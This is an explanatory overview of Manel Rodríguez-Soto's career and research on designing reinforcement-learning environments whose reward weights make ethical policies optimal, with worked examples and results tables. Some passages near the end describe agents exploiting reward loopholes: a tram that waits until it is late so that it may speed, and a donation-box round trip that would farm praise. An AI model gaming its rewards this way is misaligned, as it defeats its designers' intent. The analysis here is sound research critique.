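# Manel Rodríguez-Soto: career and research on ethical reinforcement learning

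## Who is Manel Rodríguez-Soto, and how did the work on value alignment begin?

Manel Rodríguez-Soto is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. The institute belongs to the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) and is on the campus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Rodríguez-Soto works in the institute's multi-agent systems group, which studies how autonomous programs ("agents") negotiate, coordinate and organise themselves.

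Most of Rodríguez-Soto's publications address how a designer should set the rewards that a learning agent receives so that the agent is provably better off behaving ethically. This is part of value alignment, the problem of guaranteeing that artificial agents act in accordance with human values. Rodríguez-Soto changes the rewards in the agent's surroundings and leaves its learning algorithm as it is, whereas the usual approach is to modify the agent. The idea has roots in economics and in earlier research on social rules and cooperation.

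### Career

Rodríguez-Soto's connection with IIIA began with an undergraduate internship in 2017. In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), Rodríguez-Soto thanks the two supervisors, Maite López-Sánchez and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar, for their confidence ever since that internship. A first publication followed in July 2018. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), lists "Manel Rodriguez" of IIIA among its seven authors, along with both future supervisors.

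Rodríguez-Soto's doctorate was in the University of Barcelona's programme in Engineering and Applied Sciences, but the thesis research took place at IIIA. Of the supervisors, López-Sánchez is a full professor at the university and belongs to one of the institute's associated units, and Rodríguez-Aguilar is a research professor at the institute. A Spanish state grant for training future university teachers (Formación del Profesorado Universitario, reference FPU18/03387) funded the work. The acknowledgements, dated April 2023, refer to the previous four years, so the work began around 2019.

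Rodríguez-Soto also visited Ann Nowé's laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel for this research. Nowé and Roxana Rădulescu, a specialist in multi-agent learning whom he also thanks in his thesis, were later among his co-authors on *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. The paper extends the method from one moral value to several.

Rodríguez-Soto defended the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* on 26 June 2023 and received the University of Barcelona's Extraordinary Doctoral Award for 2022–23, according to Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar's professional page. IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists Rodríguez-Soto in the institute's multi-agent group. The institute's staff list, *Personal y estudiantes*, and the group's page, *Multiagent Systems*, both give Rodríguez-Soto's rank as research fellow.

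Rodríguez-Soto and Rodríguez-Aguilar now supervise Arnau Mayoral's doctorate on the automated design of learning environments in which agents learn value-aligned behaviour. The topic directly continues Rodríguez-Soto's own thesis, and Rodríguez-Soto and Mayoral have already published together on it.

Public sources do not show what Rodríguez-Soto's first degree was, whether there was a master's degree, what the internship was about or whether the 2018 paper came from it, when the Brussels stay took place, or how the current post is funded.

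### From social rules to moral values

Neither supervisor started in ethics. López-Sánchez completed a doctorate at IIIA in 1999 and published early work on low-cost robots that cooperate to map unknown surroundings. López-Sánchez's publication list on the Universitat de Barcelona website then shows a long shift towards work on norms, rules that let independent agents coordinate, much as traffic rules do for drivers. In 2006 López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar co-wrote a paper on electronic institutions that adapt their own norms. By 2013 they and Javier Morales, whose doctorate Rodríguez-Aguilar supervised, had built IRON, a program that automatically generates whole sets of norms.

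Once norms have been generated, somebody has to decide which ones to adopt. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) addressed this choice in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, published in the year of the internship. Marc Serramià, another of Rodríguez-Aguilar's doctoral students, wrote a thesis on it, and the 2018 paper with Rodríguez-Soto brought in moral values. In that paper, Serramia and colleagues wrote that researchers had so far judged sets of norms by qualities such as simplicity, compactness and stability, and that to their knowledge nobody had asked which values the norms support.

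The method in that paper treats a norm as a permission, prohibition or obligation that applies to certain agents and a certain action. Two norms may be incompatible, one may substitute for the other, or one may be a more general version of the other. Each candidate norm gets a variable that equals 1 if the authority adopts it and 0 if not, and the variables of two incompatible norms must not add up to more than 1. A standard solver looks for the set that represents as many of the proposed norms as possible at the lowest cost, within these limits and a fixed budget. The authority supplies a value system, which is a set of moral values and a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. A set of norms is also better if it supports values that society ranks more highly.

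The paper uses border control at an airport as its example. One norm lets all passengers cross freely. Others require passengers to register a passport or fill in a form, with versions for everybody, for locals only and for visitors only. The paper gives free crossing plus a form for locals as an acceptable combination, because the example marks free crossing as incompatible with the form for everybody but not with the form for locals. This looks odd, since free crossing is supposed to require nothing further of anyone. A method like this avoids only the conflicts that a human has written down, and it also takes the values and their ranking as given.

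The thesis inherited this way of writing down a moral value, along with its dependence on human input. The norm papers evaluate norms by whether they promote or demote a value, and Rodríguez-Soto evaluates actions the same way. Serramià (2021), in *Value-aligned norm selection*, likewise stressed that the methods are general enough to suit many other ethical decisions. But the approach had to change in one respect, because the ethical course has to be worth taking for a machine that learns its own behaviour from experience. An authority that selects norms can simply enact them, and the calculation does not cover whether anyone obeys.

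People around López-Sánchez were already working on machines that learn when the doctorate began. In May 2019 Huerta Climent (2019), another student under López-Sánchez's direction, applied a formal framework for moral values to a simulated society in *Application of ethical reinforcement learning to a resource gathering scenario*. The institute's larger ethics projects started in 2022, after Rodríguez-Soto had published the first papers of the doctorate: VALAWAI, a European project on "value-aware" AI under the institute's director, Carles Sierra, and a Spanish project on the foundations of value awareness under Nardine Osman. These projects probably explain the setting of Rodríguez-Soto's present work better than its origin. For instance, a 2026 book chapter with Osman and Jordi Sabater-Mir is about using simulation to train firefighters in their organisation's values.

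### The problem in the thesis and its basic concepts

The thesis gives a graver reason for concern than any in the norm papers. Rodríguez-Soto writes that a mismatch between the objectives of artificial agents and those of humans "could have catastrophic consequences". The introduction supports this claim only by citing a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues. The applications it mentions are more immediate: robots that assist people, self-driving cars and conversational agents.

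Researchers define human values differently. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar write about the moral values of a society and its preferences among them. The thesis instead follows philosophers who treat values as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, and it uses "ethical" and "value-aligned" as synonyms. The two views could conflict, since a society may prefer something that is wrong. In practice this makes little difference to the mathematics, because in both cases a person tells the system which actions promote the value and which demote it. But it greatly affects the significance of a proof of "ethical" behaviour, which can show only that the agent will follow the value as somebody wrote it down.

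The thesis uses reinforcement learning to get an agent to honour a value. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most accumulated reward. The thesis's rationale is that ethical conduct involves many decisions in a row. An agent working for hours or months has to consider the consequences of each action, and reinforcement learning is the leading framework for such problems. By 2023 it had produced programs that beat world champions at Go.

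The thesis illustrates these terms with two agents walking along a narrow path towards their destinations, one of which has a piece of rubbish in front of it. That agent can throw the rubbish out of the way at once, which may hurt the other agent. It can also wait until the other is no longer near and push the rubbish gently aside, or carry it to the nearest bin. The moral value at stake is civility. Throwing the rubbish demotes civility, pushing it aside is neutral, and using the bin promotes civility.

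At every moment the agent is in some state, which here is the positions of the walkers and the rubbish. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number that can be positive, negative or zero), observes the new state and repeats the cycle. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. A policy is optimal if it accumulates as much reward as possible. Nothing in this procedure concerns right and wrong, so if the only reward is for arriving quickly, the optimal policy is to throw the rubbish even if someone is standing there.

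The remedy is to add a second kind of reward. In the thesis's example, the agent earns 10 for arriving as fast as possible and 5 for arriving later. These rewards represent its individual objective, the task it would pursue if there were no ethical rewards. A separate ethical reward gives 1 for using the bin and −1 for throwing. The civil walker now earns (5, 1) and the rude one (10, −1), instead of a single number each. A multi-objective Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which every action earns such a vector of rewards, one for each objective.

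The two numbers must be combined before the agent can choose. Simple addition gives 6 for the bin and 9 for throwing, so the agent would still throw. If the designer first multiplies the ethical reward by 3, the totals become 8 and 7, and the agent uses the bin. The multipliers form the weight vector, and whether the agent learns to behave ethically depends on their values. A designer could try out values and watch what the agent learns, but would find out only afterwards whether the behaviour was ethical. The thesis replaces this trial and error with a calculation that guarantees ethical behaviour in advance.

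### Two borrowed ideas

In Rodríguez-Soto's environment-designer approach, the designer changes the rewards in the agent's surroundings, not its learning algorithm, so that ethical behaviour earns the most reward. Even a basic learner that tries only to maximise its total reward should then end up behaving ethically. Rodríguez-Soto could instead have given the agent both rewards separately and a more sophisticated algorithm for balancing them, but he argues in the thesis that this makes learning harder and assumes an agent that is willing to take the ethical rewards into account. It also assumes that the designer controls how the agent learns, which is not the case when somebody else has built the agent.

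In the thesis, Rodríguez-Soto names two inspirations for this approach. One is mechanism design, a branch of economics that takes participants' preferences as fixed and looks for incentives under which their self-interested choices lead to a socially desirable outcome. The other is research on social dilemmas, situations in which everyone follows their own interest and ends up worse off than they could have been. With littering, for example, each person saves a little effort by dropping rubbish, and all of them then live with dirty streets. Scholars of social dilemmas call it a structural solution when someone changes the rules of the situation, typically by adding penalties or rewards, such as a fine for littering. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), the first paper of the doctorate, took its title from this literature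 and used the rubbish on the path as its test case.

The technique of changing incentives carries over from social dilemmas, but the argument that everyone involved comes out ahead does not. In a social dilemma, the people who face the fine also enjoy the clean streets, so they have reason to welcome the fine. The agent on the path gains nothing from civility, since it loses 5 points under its individual objective by walking to the bin, and the benefit goes to the other walker.

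The comparison with mechanism design is also imperfect, because economists in that field usually have to deal with participants whose preferences are private. In the path example, the designer can be sure that a multiplier of 3 is large enough only by knowing that the agent values a fast arrival at 10 and a late one at 5. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to control a stranger's agent, but in this form still has to know the agent's preferences.

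## What did the doctoral thesis show?

The main result of the thesis is a proof that, in any finite environment where ethical behaviour is possible, a designer can calculate rewards under which every optimal policy is ethical. Rodríguez-Soto reached this result over several papers. The 2020 paper set the rewards by hand for two agents. A 2021 paper automated the weighting of ethical against individual rewards, and a journal paper of January 2022 added a procedure for turning a moral value into rewards and completed the proof. The last paper, from October 2022, tried the method on a conversational agent.

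All of them take the environment-designer approach, so the agent can still misbehave but receives less reward if it does. The first step, reward specification, turns a moral value into positive and negative rewards for actions. The second, ethical embedding, combines these with the agent's individual rewards into one reward that makes ethical behaviour optimal.

### Turning a moral value into rewards

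*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral value as a set of norms (prohibitions, permissions and obligations) paired with an evaluation function, which scores actions from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). The norms and scores must be consistent, so prohibited actions must score below zero and obligatory actions zero or higher.

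The thesis includes an evaluation function because of a debate in moral philosophy. Traditional theories sorted actions into obligatory, prohibited and permitted. Around 1960, philosophers such as J. O. Urmson and R. M. Chisholm discussed a further category that norms alone cannot express: actions that are good but that nobody has a duty to perform, such as acts of charity.

The ethical reward is the sum of the agent's penalties and praise. The agent loses 1 for each violation of a norm, whether it does something prohibited or fails to do something obligatory, and gains the positive score of each praiseworthy action. Everything else gets 0, including actions that are blameworthy but permitted, because the authors did not want to restrict the agent's choices further. This means the designer doesn't have to score every possible action, but the agent gets no penalty for a harm that the designer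 overlooks.

In this framework, an ethical policy never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy could. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if such a policy exists, every policy that maximises the ethical reward is ethical. This is because the existing ethical policy has the best possible score on both parts of the reward, norms and praise, so any other policy with the same total must match it on both.

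The authors justify the condition that an ethical policy exists with the maxim "ought implies can", and the thesis calls it a small assumption, but it is stronger than it looks. If the walker could get the rubbish to the bin only by pushing it into the other person, the walker could still behave decently by leaving the rubbish alone. But earning the greatest possible praise would require a violation, so no policy would meet the definition and the guarantee would not apply. If the praise outweighed the penalty, an agent that maximised the ethical reward would break the norm.

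The definition also requires an ethical agent to earn the maximum possible praise, so acts that the theory introduced as optional become compulsory. Rodríguez-Soto anticipates the question of why a policy with 95% of the possible ethical reward should not count as ethical, and answers that the designer can leave optional acts out of the formalisation. This works mathematically, but it largely removes the reason for having an evaluation function. The thesis leaves a more relaxed definition to future work.

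### Calculating the weight

In the example of the path, if *w* is the weight on the ethical reward, the civil walker gets 5 + *w* and the rude one 10 − *w*. Civility pays best when

5 + *w* > 10 − *w*, that is, when *w* > 2.5.

At a weight of exactly 2.5, both walkers get 7.5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either course, so the weight must be greater than 2.5. By behaving civilly, the agent loses 5 points of individual reward and gains 2 points of ethical reward, so each ethical point must be worth more than 5/2 individual points.

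Real problems have far more than two policies, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez Aguilar, 2021) presents a three-step algorithm that makes comparing them manageable.

1. The algorithm computes part of the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one weight vector. A policy outside the hull never wins, whatever the weights, so the designer can ignore it. Only part of the hull matters because the authors fix the weight of the individual reward at 1 and give penalties and praise the same weight *w*. For this step they adapt Convex Hull Value Iteration, an algorithm that Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008.
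2. From this set it extracts the ethical-optimal policies. These are ethical and, among all ethical policies, do best on the individual objective. A walker who uses the bin and then dawdles is ethical but not ethical-optimal.
3. It looks for a value of *w* at which an ethical-optimal policy beats every other policy in the set, from every state. Each comparison is a linear inequality in which *w* is the only unknown.

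The 2022 version shortens the last step, since it is enough to compare the ethical-optimal policy with the runner-up in ethical reward. If the ethical-optimal policy has individual value V₀ and ethical value Vₑ, and the runner-up has V₀′ and Vₑ′, the weight must satisfy

*w* > (V₀′ − V₀) / (Vₑ − Vₑ′).

This is the same calculation as for the path, with 5 divided by 2. The agent then learns in an environment with a single reward, the individual reward plus *w* times the ethical reward.

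The authors also prove that a suitable weight always exists if an ethical policy does. Every unethical policy has a lower ethical total than an ethical one, so a large enough weight makes it score lower overall. There are finitely many deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in the same state), so the designer can use the largest of these weights for all of them.

Any larger weight would also work, but Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest because they want the new environment to stay as close as possible to the original. A designer who picked a huge number would still need the calculation to know it was large enough.

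### The Public Civility Game

The thesis tests these ideas mostly on the rubbish-on-the-path problem, which it calls the Public Civility Game. In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, the 2020 paper, both walkers learn at the same time on a small grid, and the rubbish starts at a random point on their way. Each walker earns 20 on arrival, loses 1 for every time step before that and loses 3 if the rubbish hits it.

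Without ethical rewards, each walker does better by being rude, whatever the other does. A rude walker has an expected payoff of 6.38 against a civil one, who gets 4.37. Two civil walkers get 5.30 each, and two rude ones get 5.45 each. Mutual rudeness is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither walker can gain by changing only their own policy. Unlike in a social dilemma, both walkers also do slightly better under mutual rudeness than under mutual civility, so they have no self-interested reason to change the game.

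The authors proved that every equilibrium is ethical if the worst result for an agent that behaves ethically is better than the best result for one that does not. The original game fails this test because the worst ethical result is 4.37 and the best unethical result is 6.38. The authors chose extra rewards by hand that make the game pass, and added them to the individual rewards. These were a penalty of 10 for throwing rubbish at the other walker and a reward of 10 for using the bin. The walkers used Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. For each of three sets of rewards, the authors ran 300 repetitions of 4,000 episodes, which covered both training and testing.

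| Rewards | Average steps to destination | Episodes in which someone is hurt | Rubbish ends up aside | Rubbish ends up in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| Individual and penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| Individual, penalty and praise | 4.08 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone ended the violence, but all the rubbish ended up in a bin only when the reward for praiseworthy conduct was added. This supports the two-part definition of a value. Nearly all of the delay comes with the penalty, and using the bin every time adds only 0.03 steps on average. The experiment also goes a little beyond the proof, which covers the game's equilibria but does not guarantee that two simple learners will find one.

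For the weighting algorithm, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* reduces the game to one learner and gives the other walker a fixed behaviour. With ethical rewards of 10 and −10, the paper lists three policies in the relevant part of the convex hull.

| Policy | Individual value | Penalties | Praise | Optimal when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
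| Avoid hitting the other walker | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The threshold follows from the last two rows: (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, a Q-learning agent learned to take the rubbish to the bin on the way to its destination. This civil behaviour lowers the agent's individual value from 4.67 to 0.59, partly because the agent discounts the future heavily. In the 2022 version of the game, each step of delay makes a reward worth 30% less.

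That version uses ethical rewards of 1 and −1 and lets the other walker stand still at the start half of the time. The threshold is 7, ten times as high, so the algorithm compensates for the scale the designer chooses for the ethical rewards. The paper's section on learning gives the weight as 0.71 and the final ethical value as 2.4. This looks like a slip, because both figures fit the older scale and the worked example just before that section uses 7.1. On the new scale, a weight of 0.71 would make throwing the rubbish optimal, so a replication should use 7.1.

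### A survey agent that learns when to ask

The last paper in the thesis, *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-game Surveys* (Roselló-Marín, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2022), addresses a more practical problem. Game designers often ask players for feedback after a session, when players have forgotten details. The paper presents an agent that asks its questions during a three-level game of Pong, a simple table-tennis video game. The moral value is respect, which here means not disturbing a player who is absorbed in the game.

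At each moment the agent either asks or waits. Its individual reward is 1 for each valid answer. It loses 2 if it asks while the player is engaged, if the answer is slow or invalid, or if it waits during a quiet moment. It earns an extra 1 for a question that gets a quick, valid answer without interrupting play. The authors used 500 simulated runs to estimate how the game moves from state to state. The algorithm then gave a threshold of 0.49237, and they set the weight to 0.5.

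After 1,000 playthroughs with Q-learning, the respectful agent asked far more questions in the menus between levels than during play. An agent with only the individual reward did the opposite. The respectful agent also got valid answers to a larger share of its questions, so in this case respect did not make the survey less effective.

That last finding deserves caution because no human took part. The authors programmed a simulated player. During play it skips 30% of the questions it does not ignore, but in the later menus it skips only 5%, so an agent that waits for those menus was bound to do better on this measure. The agent without ethical rewards probably missed the opportunity because of the same heavy discounting as in the civility game, which makes an answer ten steps away worth about 3% of an immediate one. A penalty for staying silent in a menu also has more to do with efficient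 surveying than with respect.

The guarantee is proved for a model of the game that the authors estimated from 500 runs. The chosen weight is less than 2% above the threshold, so a small error in the estimates could mean that it is too low for the real game. A larger weight would have been safer and would have kept the guarantee.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof covers tabular reinforcement learning, in which the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network and can handle much larger problems, but Rodríguez-Soto wrote in 2023 that no deep algorithm had a formal guarantee of finding an optimal policy. Without such a guarantee, a designer who used a deep algorithm to find the ethical policy and competing policies could not be sure of having found them. An agent that learned with a deep algorithm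 might also never learn the optimal policy, even in a correctly designed environment.

Rodríguez-Soto argues in defence that the field needs a formal basis for value alignment in tabular settings before it moves on to deep learning, and that deep algorithms with guarantees will probably follow. This order is reasonable, since the alternative was to train an agent and observe its behaviour. But for now the proof does not cover self-driving cars or assistive robots, which the thesis names as applications. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which is often untrue in large environments. The thesis lists this as future work.

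The restriction also weakens the claim that the designer does not need to control a stranger's algorithm, because the guarantee assumes that this algorithm finds the optimal policy. Besides the stranger's preferences, the designer needs a model of how the environment responds to each action.

To compute the convex hull, the designer has to solve the agent's whole decision problem, which also produces the ethical-optimal policy. A designer who owned the agent could install that policy directly and skip the learning. The method is therefore most useful when somebody else owns the agent, which is also when the agent's rewards are hardest to know.

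The designer must supply the moral judgements as well. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel in separating the ethical question of which moral theory to encode from the technical question of how to encode it, and they address only the technical one. They argue for explicit norms over the common alternative of learning values by observing people, because an agent that copies people picks up human habits, which may not be ethical. They also assume that the norms of a value never contradict each other, relying on Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma has good reasons on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This assumption is easier to accept for one value than for several that may conflict.

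*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a later doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg on agents that follow norms, describes the two-step method neutrally and does not test it. Alcaraz criticises whole groups of papers, partly because some methods cannot guarantee that an agent will keep to its principles when breaking them brings much more reward. This can hardly apply to the 2021 algorithm, which was designed to rule that out, and Alcaraz writes that its weighting ensures priority for ethical considerations. Two other criticisms fit better. Alcaraz says that some authors take moral values as given without asking how to obtain them, and that none of the reviewed methods for building norm-following agents, including the 2022 one, explicitly mentions agents that exploit loopholes in their rewards.

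Alcaraz studies one such loophole, "norm avoidance", in which an agent deliberately brings about an exception so that a norm no longer applies. In one example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers until it is late, and then speeds. According to Alcaraz, methods that start from written norms are prone to this, and the 2022 paper is cited as one of them. The norms in that paper have no exceptions of this kind, so an agent in the civility game can't avoid them this way. But if a designer wrote a norm with such an exception, the proof would not rule out norm avoidance, because it guarantees that the agent will do whatever earns the most reward under the rules as written, and waiting at the stop would break none of them.

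## How was the method extended to groups of agents and several values?

The weighting algorithm in the thesis handles one learner and one moral value. With several learners there is no single optimal policy, because each agent's reward also depends on what the others do, and the others change their behaviour as they learn. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) therefore looks for an equilibrium instead. Separate work with Roxana Rădulescu and Ann Nowé in Brussels replaces the single value with a ranking of several.

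### Ethical behaviour in a group

In the 2023 paper, an agent's policy is best-ethical if it is ethical-optimal given what the other agents do, meaning that it maximizes ethical reward first and individual reward second. When every agent's policy is best-ethical, the group is in a best-ethical equilibrium. Such an equilibrium can be fragile, since each agent may have a reason to behave ethically only while the others do. The paper therefore aims for dominant policies, which are an agent's best choice whatever the others do, so an agent can learn one without predicting the others' behavior.

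Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if every agent has a policy that is best-ethical whatever the others do, some weight on the ethical reward makes all these policies dominant. The argument is the same as for one agent. To find the weight, the designer splits the game into single-agent problems:

1. The designer gives every agent an arbitrary policy, such as standing still. For each agent in turn, the designer holds the others to these policies and computes the agent's best-ethical policy. The choice of arbitrary policies doesn't matter, because the answer is the same whatever the others do.
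2. The designer then holds the others to their best-ethical policies and uses the algorithm from the thesis to calculate the weight that each agent needs.
3. The largest of these weights applies to everybody. The authors think it would be unfair to give some agents more than others for the same good behaviour.

The procedure also requires that a weight that is enough when the other agents behave ethically is still enough when they do not. This condition is intended for values that a few agents can fulfil on behalf of all, as when one of several passers-by rescues a drowning child from a pond. If the condition fails, a suitable weight still exists, but the procedure may return one that is too small.

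The proof's premise is also restrictive, because it excludes cases in which the right conduct depends on what everyone else does, such as driving on the same side of the road as others. The researchers had no general test for whether a game satisfies the premise, and in 2023 they listed developing one as future work.

### The Ethical Gathering Game

The paper's example adapts the Gathering Game, a standard test in which agents collect apples on a grid. In the ethical version, two agents each need 10 apples to survive. Apples grow in three cells, and an empty cell has a 5% chance of growing a new one at each time step. When both agents step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. The ethical version also adds a donation box that either agent can give to or take from. The box holds 1, 5 or 15 apples, depending on the variant.

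An agent's individual reward is 1 for each apple it gathers, −1 for each time step with fewer than 10 apples and −1 for each apple it gives away. The moral value is beneficence, or helping others. An agent loses 1 ethical point if it takes from the box when it already has enough, and gains 0.7 if it donates from a surplus while the box has room. If ethical points are given a weight of *w*, a donation adds 0.7*w* − 1 to the agent's immediate reward, which is a gain only if *w* is above about 1.43. The calculated weights were higher: 2.2 for the small box, 2.6 for the medium one and 1.9 for the large one. With the medium box, the less efficient agent needed 2.6 and the other 1.6.

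The agents then learned at the same time, each with its own basic Q-learning algorithm. The authors ran the learned policies 50 times for 400 steps.

| Environment | Apples, weaker agent | Apples, efficient agent | Apples in box | Runs in which both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rewards | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.28 |
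| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

With ethical rewards, the efficient agent secured its own survival and then donated. The weaker agent took what it needed and, once it had enough, donated too.

The Gini ratio measures inequality, from 0 if both agents hold the same number of apples to 1 if one holds them all. It falls as the box gets bigger, but the weaker agent also ends up with fewer apples, 15.5 with the smallest box and 12.4 with the largest. Together the two agents hold 43 apples with the smallest box and 27 with the largest, and most of the difference sits unused in the box. The survival rate is a more convincing result than the fall in the Gini ratio.

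The rewards also have a loophole. An agent with enough apples can take one from the box, losing 1 ethical point, and put it back, earning 0.7. The experiment works because this round trip loses 0.3 points overall, so no agent has a reason to make it. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that the scale of these rewards doesn't matter, and that a reward of 2.34 for a donation would lead to the same equilibria. At 2.34, each round trip would gain 1.34 points, so an agent could keep earning praise by breaking the norm. The theorem behind their claim assumes a policy with both the fewest possible violations and the most possible praise. Strictly speaking, this game has no such policy, because round trips always add praise. Alcaraz's complaint that these methods do not discuss loopholes applies here.

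The authors also kept the two rewards separate and gave the agents an algorithm that puts one reward above the other. Both agents survived when they put the ethical reward first, although the efficient one had about 5 fewer apples than in the designed environment. Only the efficient agent survived when they put the individual reward first. With separate rewards, the outcome therefore depends on the agents' own priorities, whereas in the designed environment it does not.

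### Larger groups

Even this small game has more than 5 million states if the designer counts every apple. The authors reduced these to 18,432 by recording only whether an agent has no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus, and by similarly simplifying the contents of the box. In later work led by Arnau Mayoral-Macau, whose doctorate Rodríguez-Soto co-supervises, the researchers describe the earlier method as "limited to small-scale problems".

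In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) use a gathering game with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ states, too many to store in a table. They replace both exact steps with approximations based on deep reinforcement learning. A new algorithm, which always prioritises the ethical reward, learns a reference policy for the group. They then use a binary search to find the weight. The designer picks a range, here 0 to 10, trains the agents with the weight at its midpoint, and checks whether their total ethical reward is close enough to that of the reference policy. If it is, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. Six rounds narrowed the range to a width of less than 0.2.

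The experiments covered two groups of five agents. In the first, two agents were efficient, meaning they had an 85% chance of picking up an apple, compared with 15% for the others. In the second, four were efficient. The search gave a weight of 2.5 for the first group and about 1.72 for the second. When agents learned independently with these weights, all five survived in 100% of runs in the first group and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% without ethical rewards.

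In the group with only one inefficient agent, that agent still did worse than under the reference policy, with an average individual return of −18.1 against −7.9. Agents lose a point for every step they spend below the survival threshold, so the inefficient agent probably waited longer for help. The search does not prevent this because it compares only the group's total ethical reward.

Designing each environment took seven full training runs. The bigger drawback is that the guarantee does not extend to deep learning. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues have shown that the approach can work outside the tabular setting, but their evidence is experimental and comes from one game with one value.

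### From one value to a ranking

Research on norms had dealt with several values from the start, and Rodríguez-Soto contributed to a later version of it with seven co-authors, including the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. *Encoding ethics to compute value-aligned norms* (Serramia Amoros, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) defines one function for how actions relate to values and another for how norms do. As in the 2018 paper, a standard solver then chooses the norms. Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with the European Values Study, a survey of what people in Europe consider important.

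In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, presented at a workshop in May 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues applied a value system to a learning agent. Each value has its own reward, and the value system must rank every pair of values. The agent's individual objective becomes one of the values, called achievement. They took the name from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, where it means personal success based on competence. Achievement may rank anywhere except first, because "the end doesn't justify the means".

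An ethical policy is then one that comes first in lexicographic order, which compares policies on the most important value and uses the next only to break ties. In the paper's example, an agent has four possible actions, and objective 3 matters most, then objective 1, then objective 2.

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Total with weights 3, 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | −1 | 15 |
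| B | 1 | −2 | 8 | 33 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 8 | 47 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 |

B and C tie on objective 3, and C scores higher on objective 1, so C is the ethical choice, followed by B, D and A. The weighted totals give the same order. C's total is 3 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 4 × 8 = 47. The agent only needs to find the best option, not the whole order. Unweighted sums would be enough for that here, because C's is also the highest.

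In harder cases the weights matter, and the authors prove that suitable ones always exist in a finite environment. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between them on the top value, and a large enough weight makes that difference outweigh everything lower down. With infinitely many policies, the differences could be arbitrarily small, and no weight would be large enough for every case. The authors first prove the result for two objectives, then combine all the lower-ranked objectives into one and repeat the argument.

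This definition also removes the thesis's condition that an ethical policy must exist. "Ethical" now means the best policy available, which may still do some harm. A ranking always has a best policy, so the new guarantee covers every finite environment.

To find the weights, the algorithm computes the part of the convex hull in which all weights are positive and picks the ethical policy from it. With one unknown weight, a simple division was enough. With several, the authors use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. If **V\*** lists the ethical policy's results on all the objectives and **V** lists those of another policy, the program looks for the weight vector **w** that

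minimises **w** · **V\***, subject to **w** · **V\*** ≥ **w** · **V** + ε for every other policy in the set.

The dot means multiplying each result by its weight and adding the products, and ε is a small positive number that prevents ties. Every weight must be positive. Achievement has a weight of 1, which leaves the individual rewards unchanged. The authors minimise the total because they assume that incentives cost the designer something. If the ranking changes, the designer can keep the convex hull, which contains the best policy for every possible ranking, and repeat only the last two steps.

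### A car with three values

The workshop paper tests the method on a simulated car that ranks safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. The car earns 14 for arriving and loses 1 for every step before that. It loses 10 on safety for hitting one of two pedestrians, who move partly at random, and 10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy area. Of the 14 policies in the relevant part of the convex hull, the best one for achievement earns 10 on that value but loses 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The ethical policy earns 6 on achievement and loses nothing on safety or comfort. Achievement has a fixed weight of 1, and the linear program gave the other two values weights of 0.75 and 0.55. With these weights, a basic Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy.

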